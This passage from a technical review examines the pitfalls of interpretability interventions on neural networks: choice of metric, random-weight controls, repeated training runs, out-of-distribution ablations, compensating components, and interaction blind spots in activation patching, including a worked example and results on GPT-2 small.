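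The choice of measure matters too. The model scored 99.5 percent on copying and 0 percent on arithmetic. Its arithmetic accuracy could not fall, and its copying accuracy could stay the same even if the model became less confident in its correct answers. The log-probability could change in both cases. Similarly, a node classifier may predict the same class after a deletion even though the probability of that class drops from 0.99 to 0.60.

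An untrained copy of the model can serve as a control for interventions as well as for maps. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied models that plan delivery routes. Afifi used gradients to find the most important nodes, changed those nodes, and counted how often the model made a different decision. Afifi then repeated the test on a copy with random weights. If decisions change about as often in both, the explanation does not depend on what the model has learned. The same control would work equally well for nodes chosen from an attention map.

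Training a model several times from different starting values shows whether a finding holds beyond one run, which matters especially for tests that involve retraining. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 models for each graph size, and the share that learned to search approached zero as the graphs grew. A single failed run without global attention would therefore be weak evidence that the task needs it.

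### What the tests can miss

A change can harm the output simply because the altered input or vector is unlike anything in training. Deleting an atom from the middle of a molecule may leave two fragments, and setting a head's output to zero can produce vectors that never occur in a normal run. Huang acknowledges that this could explain part of the measured effect. A finding is more convincing if replacing the original values with zeros, averages or values from other inputs leads to the same conclusion in each case.

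The opposite error occurs when other parts compensate for the one removed. Suppose message passing and attention each deliver a signal of 1, and a later layer limits their sum to 1. Removing either branch alone leaves the output at 1, so both seem unnecessary, but removing both lowers it to 0. Kadem and Zheng point out that such redundancy undermines the idea that each component has an importance of its own. New components can also take over after a change, as new sinks did when Zhang and colleagues removed sink tokens.

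Testing parts one at a time can also miss interactions between them. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) analysed this problem for activation patching in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. Suppose head A outputs the number $a$, and a later head B normally copies it, so B's output $b$ equals $a$. Both numbers are 0 in the original run. The model could compute its output as either $b$ or $b+a(b-a)$.

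| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Output if the mechanism is $b$ | Output if the mechanism is $b+a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace A and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace A and hold B at its original value | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Replacing one head at a time cannot distinguish these mechanisms, because the extra term is zero whenever $a=0$ or $b=a$. They still differ in the effect of head B, since raising $b$ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output under the first mechanism but adds 1 when $a=0$ and 2 when $a=1$ under the second.

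Kadu and colleagues calculated how common such blind spots are when every connection is linear apart from a constant and the mechanism is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, the space of possible mechanisms has ten dimensions, and replacing one component at a time misses three of them. With five components, it misses 40 of 56. The result depends on the type of connection, and an idealised softmax connection has no such blind spot.

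In 185 runs on trained language models, replacing one component at a time could in principle distinguish all the mechanisms considered, but the evidence it gave was weak. In 171 of those runs, the predicted interaction had a mean-square signal more than ten times larger when both components were replaced together than when only one was.

Kadu and colleagues also tested directly whether one head's effect depended on another, in a part of GPT-2 small that helps the model complete a sentence with the right name. They changed the earlier head, then compared the outputs when the later head was held at its original value and at a replacement value. The later head's effect changed by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run. A repeat with 24 new prompts also found small changes, but they call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

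The same test would suit a hybrid, with message passing in one layer as the earlier component and an attention head in the next layer as the later one. It would show whether the head's effect stays the same when the vectors it receives from message passing change.
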